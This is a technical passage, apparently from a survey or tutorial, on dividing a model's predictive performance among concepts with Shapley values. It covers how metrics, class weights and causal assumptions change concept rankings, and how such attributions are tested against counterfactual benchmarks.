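The equal split under absolute error assumes that each surrogate predicts a median. SAGE, which divides a trained model's predictive power, averages the model's outputs over the missing features. With this averaging, a surrogate given only the degree in the hiring example predicts 1 or 3 instead of 0 or 2. Its average error is 1.8, no better than with no concepts. The award's share rises from 50% to 72%, although the target and the metric have not changed.

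*iSAGE* lists several suitable losses, including absolute error for regression, cross-entropy (log loss) for classification and Kendall's tau for rankings. Absolute error works in SAGE, but the credits partly reflect the mismatch between a mean prediction and a metric minimized by the median.

Squared error and log loss avoid this problem. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* shows that if the full model is the best possible under either loss, averaging its outputs also gives the best possible prediction for every smaller set of features. SAGE then gives the same values as refitting. With squared error, SAGE divides the explained variance among the features. With log loss, it divides their mutual information with the target, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the target.

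SAGE credits also do not depend on the scale of a concept score. Replacing every score with its logarithm leaves the credits unchanged if the model undoes the logarithm before using the score. Rescaling the target or the metric can change the credits.

The name SAGE does not settle the target either. The original method measures loss against the true label. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also calls its measure SAGE, but uses the model's own output f(X) as the target:

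V(S) = −E[(f(X) − E[f(X) | X_S])²].

This is zero for the full set and minus the variance of the model's output for the empty set, so the credits add up to that variance. The credits would be the same for two models with the same outputs, even if one were usually right and the other usually wrong.

The true label is a better target than the model's output for finding faults in data. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, the researchers shifted the month by one in test data for a model that predicts the success of a bank's marketing calls. This lowered both the model's accuracy and the month's SAGE value. Dividing the model's output among the features might not have revealed the error, because the model still responds to a wrongly recorded month.

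### Rescaling a metric can reverse a ranking

Two metrics can agree on which of any two coalitions predicts better and still rank the concepts differently. R-squared and its square root are an example. The square root is the correlation between a regression's predictions and the target, and it rises whenever R-squared does.

Suppose an auditor explains another hiring model's score with tone, experience and education. Their correlations with the score are 0.3 for tone, 0.1 for experience and 0.7 for education. Tone and experience are uncorrelated. The correlation with education is −0.1207 for tone and −0.4827 for experience, since applicants who spent longer in education have had less time to work. A linear regression on each coalition gives:

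| Coalition | R-squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Experience | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Tone, experience | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Tone, education | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Experience, education | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.918 | 0.958 |

Experience predicts almost nothing alone because experienced applicants tend to have less education, and the two effects nearly cancel. Once education is in the regression, experience adds 0.25 to R-squared and tone adds only 0.15. The Shapley values are:

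| Metric | Tone | Experience | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.649 |
| Square root of R-squared | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.657 |
| Reduction in root mean squared error | 0.117 | 0.141 | 0.456 |

The last row is in standard deviations of the score. Experience ranks above tone in the first and third rows but below it in the second.

The difference between the two credits shows why. For three concepts, it simplifies to

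φ(tone) − φ(experience) = ½[v(tone) − v(experience)] + ½[v(tone, education) − v(experience, education)].

Tone does better in the first comparison, and experience does better in the second. Under R-squared, the gaps are 0.08 and −0.10, so experience is 0.01 ahead on average. Taking the square root of R-squared stretches differences between small values and compresses differences between large ones. The gaps become 0.20 and −0.06, which puts tone 0.07 ahead. Root mean squared error has the opposite effect and increases experience's lead.

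With only two concepts, an increasing rescaling of the metric cannot reverse their order, because the difference between their credits is v(first) − v(second) and the rescaling does not change which value is larger. A third concept adds a second comparison, and the scale determines how much each comparison counts.

Even with two concepts, though, rescaling changes the shares. For the award and the degree, dividing the standard deviation of the explained score instead of its variance changes the split from 90/10 to 82/18. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) proves that, for a sum of two random quantities, the shares of variance are at least as unequal as the shares of standard deviation, and conjectures the same for sums of more than two.

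Rescaling can also make the calculation harder. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) shows that in this variance game, where v(S) is the variance of the sum of the quantities in S, each quantity's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. The authors know of no such formula for the standard deviation, so an analyst with many quantities would have to sample coalitions or permutations.

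### Measures of fit for yes-or-no decisions

Logistic regression models of a decision have several substitutes for R-squared, some of which are rescalings of one another. Let L₀ be the log loss with no concepts and Δ the reduction in log loss from a coalition of concepts. McFadden's version is Δ/L₀. The Cox–Snell version is 1 − exp(−2Δ), and Nagelkerke's version divides the Cox–Snell value by its largest possible value.

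Dividing by a constant does not affect the shares, so McFadden's version gives the award the same 16% as log loss. The Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke versions both give it 15%. The gap is small here. But all these measures increase with Δ, so with three or more concepts, switching from McFadden's version to either of the others can reverse a ranking, as the square root did.

Dominance analysis, a statistical method for comparing predictors, is a useful check. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to every coalition that contains neither. If neither predictor dominates the other, the analyst can compare their average contributions. Averaging within each coalition size and then across sizes gives the Shapley value. Azen and Traxel extended this method to logistic regression in 2009, using substitutes for R-squared.

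Complete dominance does not change under any increasing rescaling, because it depends only on which coalition in each pair has the higher value. Education completely dominates both other concepts in the example, so it ranks first under every such rescaling. Neither tone nor experience dominates the other, so their order depends on the scale. An auditor who has already stored the value of every coalition can check each pair of concepts without further training.

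### Class weights are part of the metric

Accuracy gives every case the same weight, so common classes count for more than rare ones. Because Shapley values are additive, a concept's overall credit is a weighted average of its credits on each class, as with ConceptSHAP's class credits. If a share p of cases are "yes", the overall credit is p times the concept's credit on the "yes" cases plus (1 − p) times its credit on the "no" cases. Changing these weights changes the metric that is divided among the concepts.

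Suppose a moderation model flags 100 of 1,000 posts. Insults appear in 60 of the flagged posts and in 45 of the other 900. Threats appear in the remaining 40 flagged posts and nowhere else. The surrogate flags a post if it contains any concept in the coalition, so the empty coalition flags nothing. No post contains both concepts, so for the first four rows below each concept contributes the same amount in either order. All the credits are in percentage points:

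| Metric | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on flagged posts | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy on other posts | −5 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all posts | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 27.5 | 20 |
| F1 score | 41.5 | 40.1 |

When accuracy is measured on all posts, insults get a credit of 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 and threats get 0.1 × 40 = 4.0, so threats lead. Balanced accuracy gives each class a weight of one half. Insults then get 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 5 = 27.5 and threats get 0.5 × 40 = 20, so insults lead. The two concepts tie when flagged posts carry 20% of the weight, and insults lead at any higher weight.

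The share of flagged posts in the test set has the same effect as an explicit weight. If an analyst collects extra flagged posts to have enough to study, and divides ordinary accuracy among the concepts, insults will gain credit relative to threats. She can undo this by weighting each class by its share of the posts the model sees in practice.

Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games usually has no particular meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the additivity axiom "mathematically convenient". The sum has a meaning here because total accuracy is made up of the accuracy on each class. The argument assumes that each coalition makes the same predictions under both sets of weights. If the analyst also retrains her surrogates with the new weights, their predictions may change, and she has to recalculate the credits.

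### Accuracy against F1

The F1 score is a common metric when one class is rare. It is twice the number of correct "yes" predictions divided by the sum of the number of "yes" predictions and the number of true "yes" cases, so it does not count correct "no" predictions. Because F1 is a ratio, it is not a weighted sum of the two class accuracies, and a concept's credit under F1 cannot be calculated from its credits for those accuracies alone. In the moderation example, insults receive the most credit under F1 by a small margin, although threats receive more than twice as much credit as insults under accuracy.

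Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, measured how often this choice matters in practice. Their players are training examples instead of concepts. The value of a set of examples is the performance, on separate test data, of a classifier trained on that set. They calculated each example's credit under accuracy and under F1, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

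| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.95 means that the two metrics order about 97% of pairs of concepts the same way. At −0.47, they order only about 27% the same way. The figures are averages over five sampling runs, and the standard errors of the Shapley values are at most 0.02.

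A formula in the paper suggests how the rankings can become almost opposite. Let λ be the share of cases that a classifier correctly labels "yes", γ the share that it labels "yes", rightly or wrongly, and π the share that are truly "yes". Then

accuracy = 1 − π + 2λ − γ and F1 = 2λ/(γ + π).

For a classifier that very rarely predicts "yes", F1 is approximately 2λ/π. A false "yes" then lowers accuracy but hardly affects F1. Suppose 20% of cases are truly "yes". A classifier that always predicts "no" has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0, while one that always predicts "yes" has an accuracy of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. A training example that makes the classifier more likely to predict "yes" can therefore gain credit under F1 and lose it under accuracy.

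This may also be why the Banzhaf rankings were more stable on seven of the eight datasets. The Shapley value gives far more weight to very small coalitions than the Banzhaf value does, and a classifier trained on only a few examples often predicts the same label for nearly everyone.

Tamine and colleagues then place each training example in a plane, with its credit for λ as one coordinate and its credit for γ as the other. Any metric that is a weighted sum of λ and γ corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the examples' order along that direction is their ranking under the metric. Many other metrics, including F1, are approximately weighted sums of λ and γ. An analyst can do the same with concepts by calculating the two credits for each concept once, then rotating the direction to see which weights would change the order.

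The large reversals may not occur with concepts. A training set has hundreds of nearly interchangeable examples, many with credits close to zero, so small changes can reorder them. An analyst usually has a few concepts with larger differences between them. The experiment shows that the choice between two standard metrics can have a large effect on a real dataset, but it does not measure how often that choice changes a ranking of concepts.

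### One method, several metrics

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, leave the choice of metric to the analyst. Their measure, SPVIM, sets v(S) to the highest performance achievable when predicting the true outcome from the features in S. The metric can be R-squared, deviance (a measure based on log loss), AUC or accuracy. Because v(S) uses the best possible prediction, adding a feature never lowers it, so no true SPVIM value is negative, though estimates can fall slightly below zero.

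The method refits a model for each sampled coalition and calculates the credits by weighted regression, as Kernel SHAP does. Williamson and Feng show that the number of sampled coalitions only needs to grow in proportion to the number of cases. Beyond that, most of the remaining error comes from limited data.

Williamson and Feng used R-squared in a simulation and AUC in an analysis of deaths among 4,000 intensive-care patients, so their results do not show whether the ranking of the patients' features depends on the metric. It could, because if most patients survive, a model using one feature may predict survival for everyone, and that feature then adds nothing to accuracy even if it raises AUC. Williamson and Feng note that a feature's estimated contribution can realistically be exactly zero with accuracy, but rarely is with R-squared.

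Williamson and Feng analyzed the patient data once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The two SPVIM rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71, while the two rankings based on the average size of SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.37. Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP values are a poor substitute for SPVIM.

This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict death, but an auditor wants to know which ones a particular model uses. SHAP divides the output of one fitted model among its features, and two models that predict equally well can use different features. Low agreement between their SHAP rankings may therefore reflect a real difference between the models, which SPVIM largely removes by design. The confidence intervals for SPVIM were also wide, so a correlation of 0.71 does not mean that either ranking was precise.

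### Catch credit and false-fail blame

Grading checklists are an unusually clear case because their exact Shapley values take almost no computation. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that grade text by answering a list of yes-or-no checks. A text passes only if every answer is "yes". The players are the checks, and v(S) is 1 if at least one check in S fails the text and 0 otherwise.

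If k checks fail a text, each of them gets a credit of 1/k. When the checks are added in a random order, only the first failing check changes the verdict from pass to fail, and each of the k is equally likely to come first. A check that does not fail the text never changes the verdict, so it is a null player and gets no credit.

The same formula applies to concepts when a surrogate outputs "yes" if any concept is present. Of every 100 applicants in the first hiring example, 5 have only the award, 45 have only the degree and 5 have both. The award gets credit for 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 invitations and the degree for 47.5, again a 14/86 split.

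This game divides the checklist's verdict among its checks. Asgari and colleagues use the true labels only afterwards, to add up each check's credits separately for flawed and correct texts. The total on flawed texts is the check's *catch credit*, and the total on correct texts is its *false-fail blame*. A check has a *unique catch* when it alone fails a flawed text.

In their worked example, check A alone fails one flawed report, A and B fail a second, and B, C and D fail a third. D also fails one correct report, and a second correct report passes. The final column below subtracts blame from catch credit:

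| Check | Catch credit | Blame | Unique catches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |

The differences add up to 2. An empty checklist passes every report and classifies two of the five correctly, while the full checklist classifies four correctly. Dividing each difference by five therefore gives that check's Shapley share of the gain in accuracy. Catch credit and blame are class credits, and accuracy combines them, weighted by the proportions of flawed and correct reports.

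A useless checklist can have high accuracy when most of the reports are flawed. In the main experiment, a language model wrote a checklist for reports on the security of 12 synthetic cloud systems. The checklist caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. If 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98.6 + 0.1 × 5.6, or 89%. If half are flawed, it is 52%. An empty checklist, which passes every report, would score 10% and 50% respectively. The gain to divide among the checks therefore shrinks from 79 percentage points to 2, although the checks' answers for each report stay the same.

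The share of flawed reports can also change which of two checklists looks better. A hand-written checklist passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 90% when half the reports are flawed, far above the other checklist's 52%, but only 85% when nine in ten are flawed. Asgari and colleagues say the other checklist becomes more accurate once more than 80% of reports are flawed, though these rates imply a threshold of about 86%.

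They then asked language models to improve the checklists over several rounds of review. In 12 such series, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 179 had caught at least one flawed report, and 78 had caught one that no other check caught. Only 2 had any blame for failing a correct report. The models thus deleted mostly harmless and often useful checks, while keeping or adding many that failed correct reports. Counting how often each check fails a report would not have shown this, because the count combines flawed reports with correct ones.

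The 186 deletions are not independent pieces of evidence, because the 12 series started from only two sets of checklists and every model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. The closed form also assumes that the answer to one check does not depend on which other checks are on the list. When the researchers graded the same checks within shorter or longer lists, 2.1–3.5% of answers changed, about as many as when they regraded an identical list.

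Blame also depends on the rule for combining checks. If the checklist allowed one failed check, a text that failed only one would pass. A text that failed two or more would still fail, with the blame split equally among those checks. With the same answers, the share of correct reports that passed would rise from 5.6% to 69.4%, and total blame would fall from 34 reports to 11.

Credit also depends on which flaws the test set contains. A check for a rare flaw gets no catch credit if no labelled report has that flaw. Asgari and colleagues tried a rule against deleting any check with a unique catch. For one kind of omission, each system had a single labelled example, and they withheld that label when testing the rule on that report. The rule then allowed them to delete the check that caught the omission, and the share of such omissions caught fell from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

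### Choosing and reporting a metric

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms hold but the values are unsuitable for selecting features. It concludes that the game has to match the purpose of the selection. The same applies to crediting concepts, and the following rules make the match easier to check.

1. **Fix the target before the metric.** To explain a model, the target should be its score or decision, not the true label. If it is a decision, the report should give the threshold.

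2. **Choose the metric by the errors that matter.** R-squared suits a score when a few large errors are worse than many small ones, and absolute error suits one when they are not. For a decision, log loss credits a concept for improving the surrogate's probabilities, while accuracy credits it only for changing answers. If missing a "yes" costs more than a false alarm, the class weights should reflect that cost.

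3. **Make each coalition's prediction suit the metric.** Absolute error calls for medians and squared error for means. Otherwise, a concept may lose credit because of the way the surrogate predicts.

4. **Report the values of the empty and full coalitions.** A share of 94% means little if the concepts together raise accuracy by two points. For the first hiring example, an auditor could write that the target was the decision at a threshold of 1, that the model invited 55% of applicants, and that the two concepts raised accuracy from 55% to 100%, with 2.5 points for the award and 42.5 for the degree.

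5. **Give class credits separately when the target is a decision.** Readers can then apply their own weights. A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between a concept that does nothing and one whose catches and false alarms cancel out.

6. **Repeat the division with a second defensible metric.** If the auditor has stored each coalition's predictions, she can usually score them with another metric in seconds, although a metric that needs medians may require new surrogates. Where two metrics disagree about the order of two concepts, she should report both orders and name the metric behind each.

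7. **Choose the metric before looking at the credits.** Several metrics are often defensible, so someone who tries them all can pick the one that puts a favoured concept first, or an embarrassing one last.

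## Testing the attributions against what the model uses

Even with a well-chosen metric, a concept can get a lot of credit without the model using it. An auditor who reports that education matters to a hiring model could mean that education helps predict the model's score, that the network's activations contain information about education, or that changing an applicant's education would change the score.

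A concept can predict the output without affecting it. Under R-squared, age received a credit of 0.32 although the hiring model did not use it. A network can also represent a concept without using it, as when its activations encode an applicant's gender but its later layers do not use that information. Conversely, a concept can affect the output but receive no credit. If every applicant in the dataset has a driving licence, the licence gets no credit under any metric because it never varies, even if the model would reject anyone without one.

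A performance attribution with the model's output as its target supports only the claim that the concepts predict that output. ConceptSHAP computes its concept scores from the network's activations, so its credits also provide some evidence that the network represents the concepts. The credits do not establish that the later layers use the concepts, because the mapping that ConceptSHAP trains can turn a background clue into the activations of an animal. Testing whether a concept affects the output requires changing the concept and checking whether the output changes.

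### Texts with known counterfactuals

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy, a benchmark for such tests on text, in January 2026. Each test case pairs a text with its counterfactual, the text that would have resulted if one concept had been different. In an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, people wrote the counterfactuals for short restaurant reviews, but they had to guess what else would change along with the concept.

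LIBERTy calculates those other changes with a structural causal model, a set of equations that derive each concept from its causes and random noise. One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, and its equation for the nurse's department is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 (family practice) to 3 (emergency). Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race has four codes. GPT-4o writes the interview from the concept values, an invented persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers:

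1. keep the original noise, persona and template;
2. set one concept to a new value;
3. recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. LIBERTy therefore measures the total effect of gender, including the part that acts through the department. In the equation for the risk of violence, being male adds 0.5 directly. It also raises the department code by 0.5, which adds another 0.25, ignoring rounding. An auditor who wanted only the direct effect would have to hold the department fixed.

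The other two datasets contain the job applicants' statements and posts to a medical forum, from which a model predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on each task, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training.

Human annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. Some of the counterfactual applications may therefore not express the change that LIBERTy records, which makes the measured effects for that dataset less reliable.

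### ConceptSHAP against the measured effects

The reference effect of a concept change is the model's output for the counterfactual minus its output for the original, a vector with one number per class. An explanation method has to estimate this vector without seeing the counterfactual. LIBERTy's *error distance* is the average of the cosine distance, the straight-line distance and the difference in length between the estimate and the reference, so it is zero when the two match exactly.

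Error distance is unsuitable for methods whose scores are on a different scale, so Toker and colleagues added *order-faithfulness*, the share of comparisons that a method puts in the right order. If changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.20 and changing volunteering raises it by 0.05, a method gets the order right for that class if it scores education higher than volunteering.

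ConceptSHAP ranks concepts over a whole dataset, so the researchers tested it only as a global method. The reference ranking orders concepts by the sum of the absolute values of their average effects on each class. Order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs ranked in the same order as in the reference, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

They ran ConceptSHAP only on the three fine-tuned models, using concept directions from TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues. TCAV has no score of its own in the benchmark. The strongest competitors were matching methods. To estimate the effect of a different age on one applicant's result, they find the three most similar texts with the desired age and compare the model's outputs. One version judges similarity with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the task, and another, ConVecs, uses predicted concept values. These are the average scores for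 the three fine-tuned models, calculated from the published result for each:

| Method | Nurses | Diseases | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.464 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.810 | 0.429 | 0.512 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.921 | 0.873 | 0.774 |
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.921 | 0.857 | 0.845 |

The nine ConceptSHAP rankings put 88 of 210 pairs in the right order. Random rankings would put 105 in the right order on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the nine rankings are independent. ConceptSHAP's result is therefore consistent with guessing and doesn't show that the method did worse than that.

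This result has several possible explanations. ConceptSHAP divides accuracy on the true label among the concepts, while the reference measures changes in the output. The reference also includes effects that pass through other concepts. Finally, a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may be a poor fit for a concept with four values, such as the nurse's department. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right, but its result agrees with the film-review test, in which the credits poorly predicted which phrases changed the network's output most.

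Matching also has limits. Averaged over the datasets, the error distance for individual texts was 0.16 when the fine-tuned DeBERTa was used to explain another DeBERTa model, but 0.48 when it was used to explain GPT-4o. The similarity between the two DeBERTa models probably helped.

### Why a test needs a surrogate and a loss

When no counterfactuals are available, a researcher can test whether an explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, do this for methods that discover their own concepts in image networks. An explanation E(x) consists of concept scores and importances, and these are not yet an output. A surrogate s has to turn them into one, and a loss d has to measure how far it is from the network's output φ(x). The faithfulness error is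 then the average of

d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

over the inputs. A complex surrogate can make an explanation look faithful, as noted for ConceptSHAP, and a loss that checks only the top class can miss errors on all the others.

Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate computes the score for each class as the sum of its concept scores, each weighted by the concept's importance. One of their losses, which ranges from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities.

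They then checked the tests themselves. A perfect explanation of a network's last layer uses that layer's own weights as its concepts and importances. They randomised first the importances and then the concepts as well, which should make the results progressively worse. The comparison included ConceptSHAP's trained mapping and the surrogate of ICE, an earlier method that reconstructs activations without training:

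| Surrogate | Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | Same top class as network | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | Same top class as network | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Weighted sum | Same top class as network | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum | Probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's mapping has about a million trainable parameters, and it recovered the network's top class almost every time even with random concepts. High recovered accuracy therefore does not prove that the concepts mean anything. Its 9.0% for the perfect explanation must come from a training failure, because that explanation contains everything needed to reproduce the class scores. Neither ConceptSHAP's surrogate nor ICE's uses the importances, so randomising them had no effect on either. The last two rows show why a suitable loss is needed.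 With random importances, the weighted sum still matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were badly wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja next compared seven explanation methods, with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises about 100 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active directions out of many, had the lowest probability error, 0.195. ConceptSHAP had an error of 0.882, almost the same as the random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

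That conclusion partly depends on the scale of the importances. CRAFT, another of the seven, matched the network's top class for 90.6% of images but had a probability error of 0.878. Class scores that are too small produce nearly equal probabilities even when they are in the right order. A Shapley value is a share of accuracy, so it may not be the right size for a weight in a sum. But scale cannot explain all of ConceptSHAP's error, because its weighted sum matched the top class only 6.3% of the time, and multiplying every importance by the same positive number would not change that. The result is good evidence against using ConceptSHAP values as weights, at least in the last layer, the only layer tested.

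### Deletion and insertion tests

A more common test removes concepts one at a time, from most to least important, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with the concepts missing and adds them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed both tests for pixels in 2018, scored them by the area under the curve.

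Hama and colleagues prove that ordering features by Shapley value does not always give the largest insertion area. The animal example is a counterexample if v replaces the model's output. The values along the Shapley order A, B, C add up to 0 + 40 + 50 + 80 = 170, while those along A, C, B add up to 0 + 40 + 60 + 80 = 180.

Their proof uses interaction terms. With n features, a term whose last member joins in position p counts n − p + 1 times, because it stays in the curve until the end. Suppose three features have individual terms of 3, 2 and 1, and features 1 and 2 have an interaction of −1.5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. The areas, leaving out the constant starting value, are

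- order 1, 2, 3: 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 11
- order 1, 3, 2: 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 11.5

Putting feature 2 last delays the negative interaction. For each feature, the curve contains only one of the many contributions that the Shapley value averages.

Ranking features by Shapley value maximises the area under the insertion curve if the features do not interact. Hama and colleagues extend this to any increasing function of a model without interactions, which includes logistic regression. When they compared six methods on models of house prices and particle collisions, Kernel SHAP did best overall, so the Shapley order may often be close to the best one. Still, a ranking that does poorly on an insertion test may come from correct Shapley values.

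Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for a different reason. Setting a concept score to zero may not remove the concept, and may disturb other concepts or create activations the network never produces on real images. The choice of blank input also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image rather than a grey one because an oval patch on a grey background could look like a balloon. The tests also don't check the sizes of the credits, since only their order affects the curve.

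### Sobol indices and CRAFT

CRAFT, a method from Fel and colleagues, finds concepts by splitting a network's activations into non-negative parts. It then varies the strengths of the concepts at random and measures how much each contributes to the variance of a class score Y. Its measure is the total Sobol index,

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all concepts except i]) / Var(Y),

the share of variance that remains unexplained when every other concept is known. This is the loss on removal from the animal example, with explained variance as the metric.

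The total index and the Shapley value treat interactions differently. For the target X₁ + X₂X₃ from Iooss and Prieur, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 when the inputs are independent. The product accounts for half the variance and is lost if either X₂ or X₃ is removed, so each of them has a total index of 0.5. X₁ accounts for the other half and also has a total index of 0.5, so the three indices add up to 1.5. The total index is useful for measuring what would be lost without a concept, but because the indices can add up to more than 1, the Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed total.

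CRAFT varies the concepts independently, so it has the same advantage and drawback as independent filling. A concept that the later layers ignore gets zero, but some of the combinations may never occur in real images. Unlike recovered accuracy, CRAFT's index is evidence about the effect of changing a concept at that layer.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats concept importance as a form of attribution, with concept scores in place of pixels. The choice of attribution method therefore matters little when the layers after the concepts are linear. If a class score is a constant plus the sum of wₖcₖ, where cₖ is a concept's score and wₖ its weight, then setting concept k to zero always subtracts wₖcₖ from the class score. Deletion, the slope multiplied by the concept score, and the Shapley value of the output all give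 this number. Because the concepts don't interact, ordering them by wₖcₖ also maximises the insertion area. A total Sobol index ranks concepts by the size of wₖcₖ and ignores its sign. When concepts are taken from earlier layers, they interact and the methods can disagree. These results don't apply to ConceptSHAP, which divides accuracy over a dataset among the concepts.

### How many concepts to include

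Kumar and Ahuja found that adding concepts made explanations more faithful for some methods but not others. With more concepts, ConceptSHAP, ICE and CRAFT improved only slightly or got worse on at least one loss. Two methods that let a concept cover several directions improved steadily, then levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at which the improvement stops.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) reports human studies that put the upper bound on how many concepts to show a reader at 32 or fewer, beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice. A shorter list may be better. The limit applies to what one reader sees at a time, so a network with 100 classes can have five concepts per class if the reader looks at one class at a time.

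Exact calculation is infeasible even at the ceiling of 32 concepts, which form about 4.3 billion coalitions. An analyst with 100 concepts should not just delete 68 of them, because a deleted concept's credit can move to correlated concepts that remain, as age's credit moved to experience under conditional filling. She can instead merge related concepts into groups before dividing the credit, or divide it among all 100 and report the combined credit of those she does not list.

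### Interventions inside the value function

Another approach is to build the intervention into the Shapley calculation. Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, and Parafita and colleagues made them practical for complicated causal graphs. The value function is

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)],

the average output Y if someone set the concepts in S to the explained case's values s and let the consequences follow. Under conditional filling, learning that an applicant is experienced also suggests that she is older. Under do-Shapley, giving her more experience does not make her older.

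If a concept that the model does not use is correlated with one that it does, its do-Shapley value depends on the reason for the correlation. The score of the applicant from the discussion of filling depends only on her experience. If age causes experience and nothing else links them, setting her age raises her expected score by 8 points. The do-Shapley values are then 6 for experience and 4 for age, the same as under conditional filling. Suppose instead that the second concept is the salary she requests, which also has a correlation of 0.8 with experience but is caused by it. Changing the request does not change her experience or her score, so the request gets 0 and experience gets 10. Parafita and colleagues prove that, in general, a variable gets zero credit if it is not a direct or indirect cause of the output.

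Their salary example has three yes-or-no variables. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and the probability of a high salary is 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority. For an employee with a "yes" on all three, their equations give a probability of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.39. The three value functions divide the difference as follows:

| Value function | Age | Education | Seniority |
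|---|---|---|---|
| Independent filling | 0 | 0.313 | 0.195 |
| Conditional filling | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.185 |
| do-Shapley | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 |

Age gets the most credit under do-Shapley, although it is not in the salary formula. Parafita and colleagues consider this the more reliable explanation because age affects salaries through education and seniority. Independent filling, which gives age zero credit, is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know which inputs the formula uses. do-Shapley suits questions about how a person's result would have changed if something about that person had been different.

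The method needs strong assumptions. The analyst has to know the causal graph, and reversing one arrow can change an unused concept's credit from 4 points to 0. Every combination of values must have some chance of occurring, so the method can't be used on a dataset that includes both age and years of experience, because no 22-year-old could have thirty years of experience. Hidden common causes may also make some of the averages impossible to determine from the data, and then the calculation has to stop.

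When the averages can be determined, Parafita and colleagues train one causal model on the data and use it for every coalition. In a simulation repeated 30 times, flexible models estimated the do-Shapley values much more accurately than a linear one. All the models used the correct causal graph, so the simulation did not test the assumption most likely to fail in practice, which is that the graph is correct.

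The graph can also save computation. If age affects the output only through education and seniority, setting age changes nothing once both are fixed, so the algorithm can reuse the stored value for the coalition without age. With 100 variables and 1,000 permutations, this shortcut reduced the time to explain one case from 26 minutes to 21. It saves no time if every variable affects the output directly.

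For most collections of real text, nobody knows the causal graph of the concepts. LIBERTy's graphs are part of its design, so a researcher could calculate do-Shapley values there by setting the concepts in each coalition, generating new texts and averaging the model's outputs. These values would divide the model's actual responses among the concepts, and comparing ConceptSHAP's credits with them would remove one possible reason for ConceptSHAP's low score.
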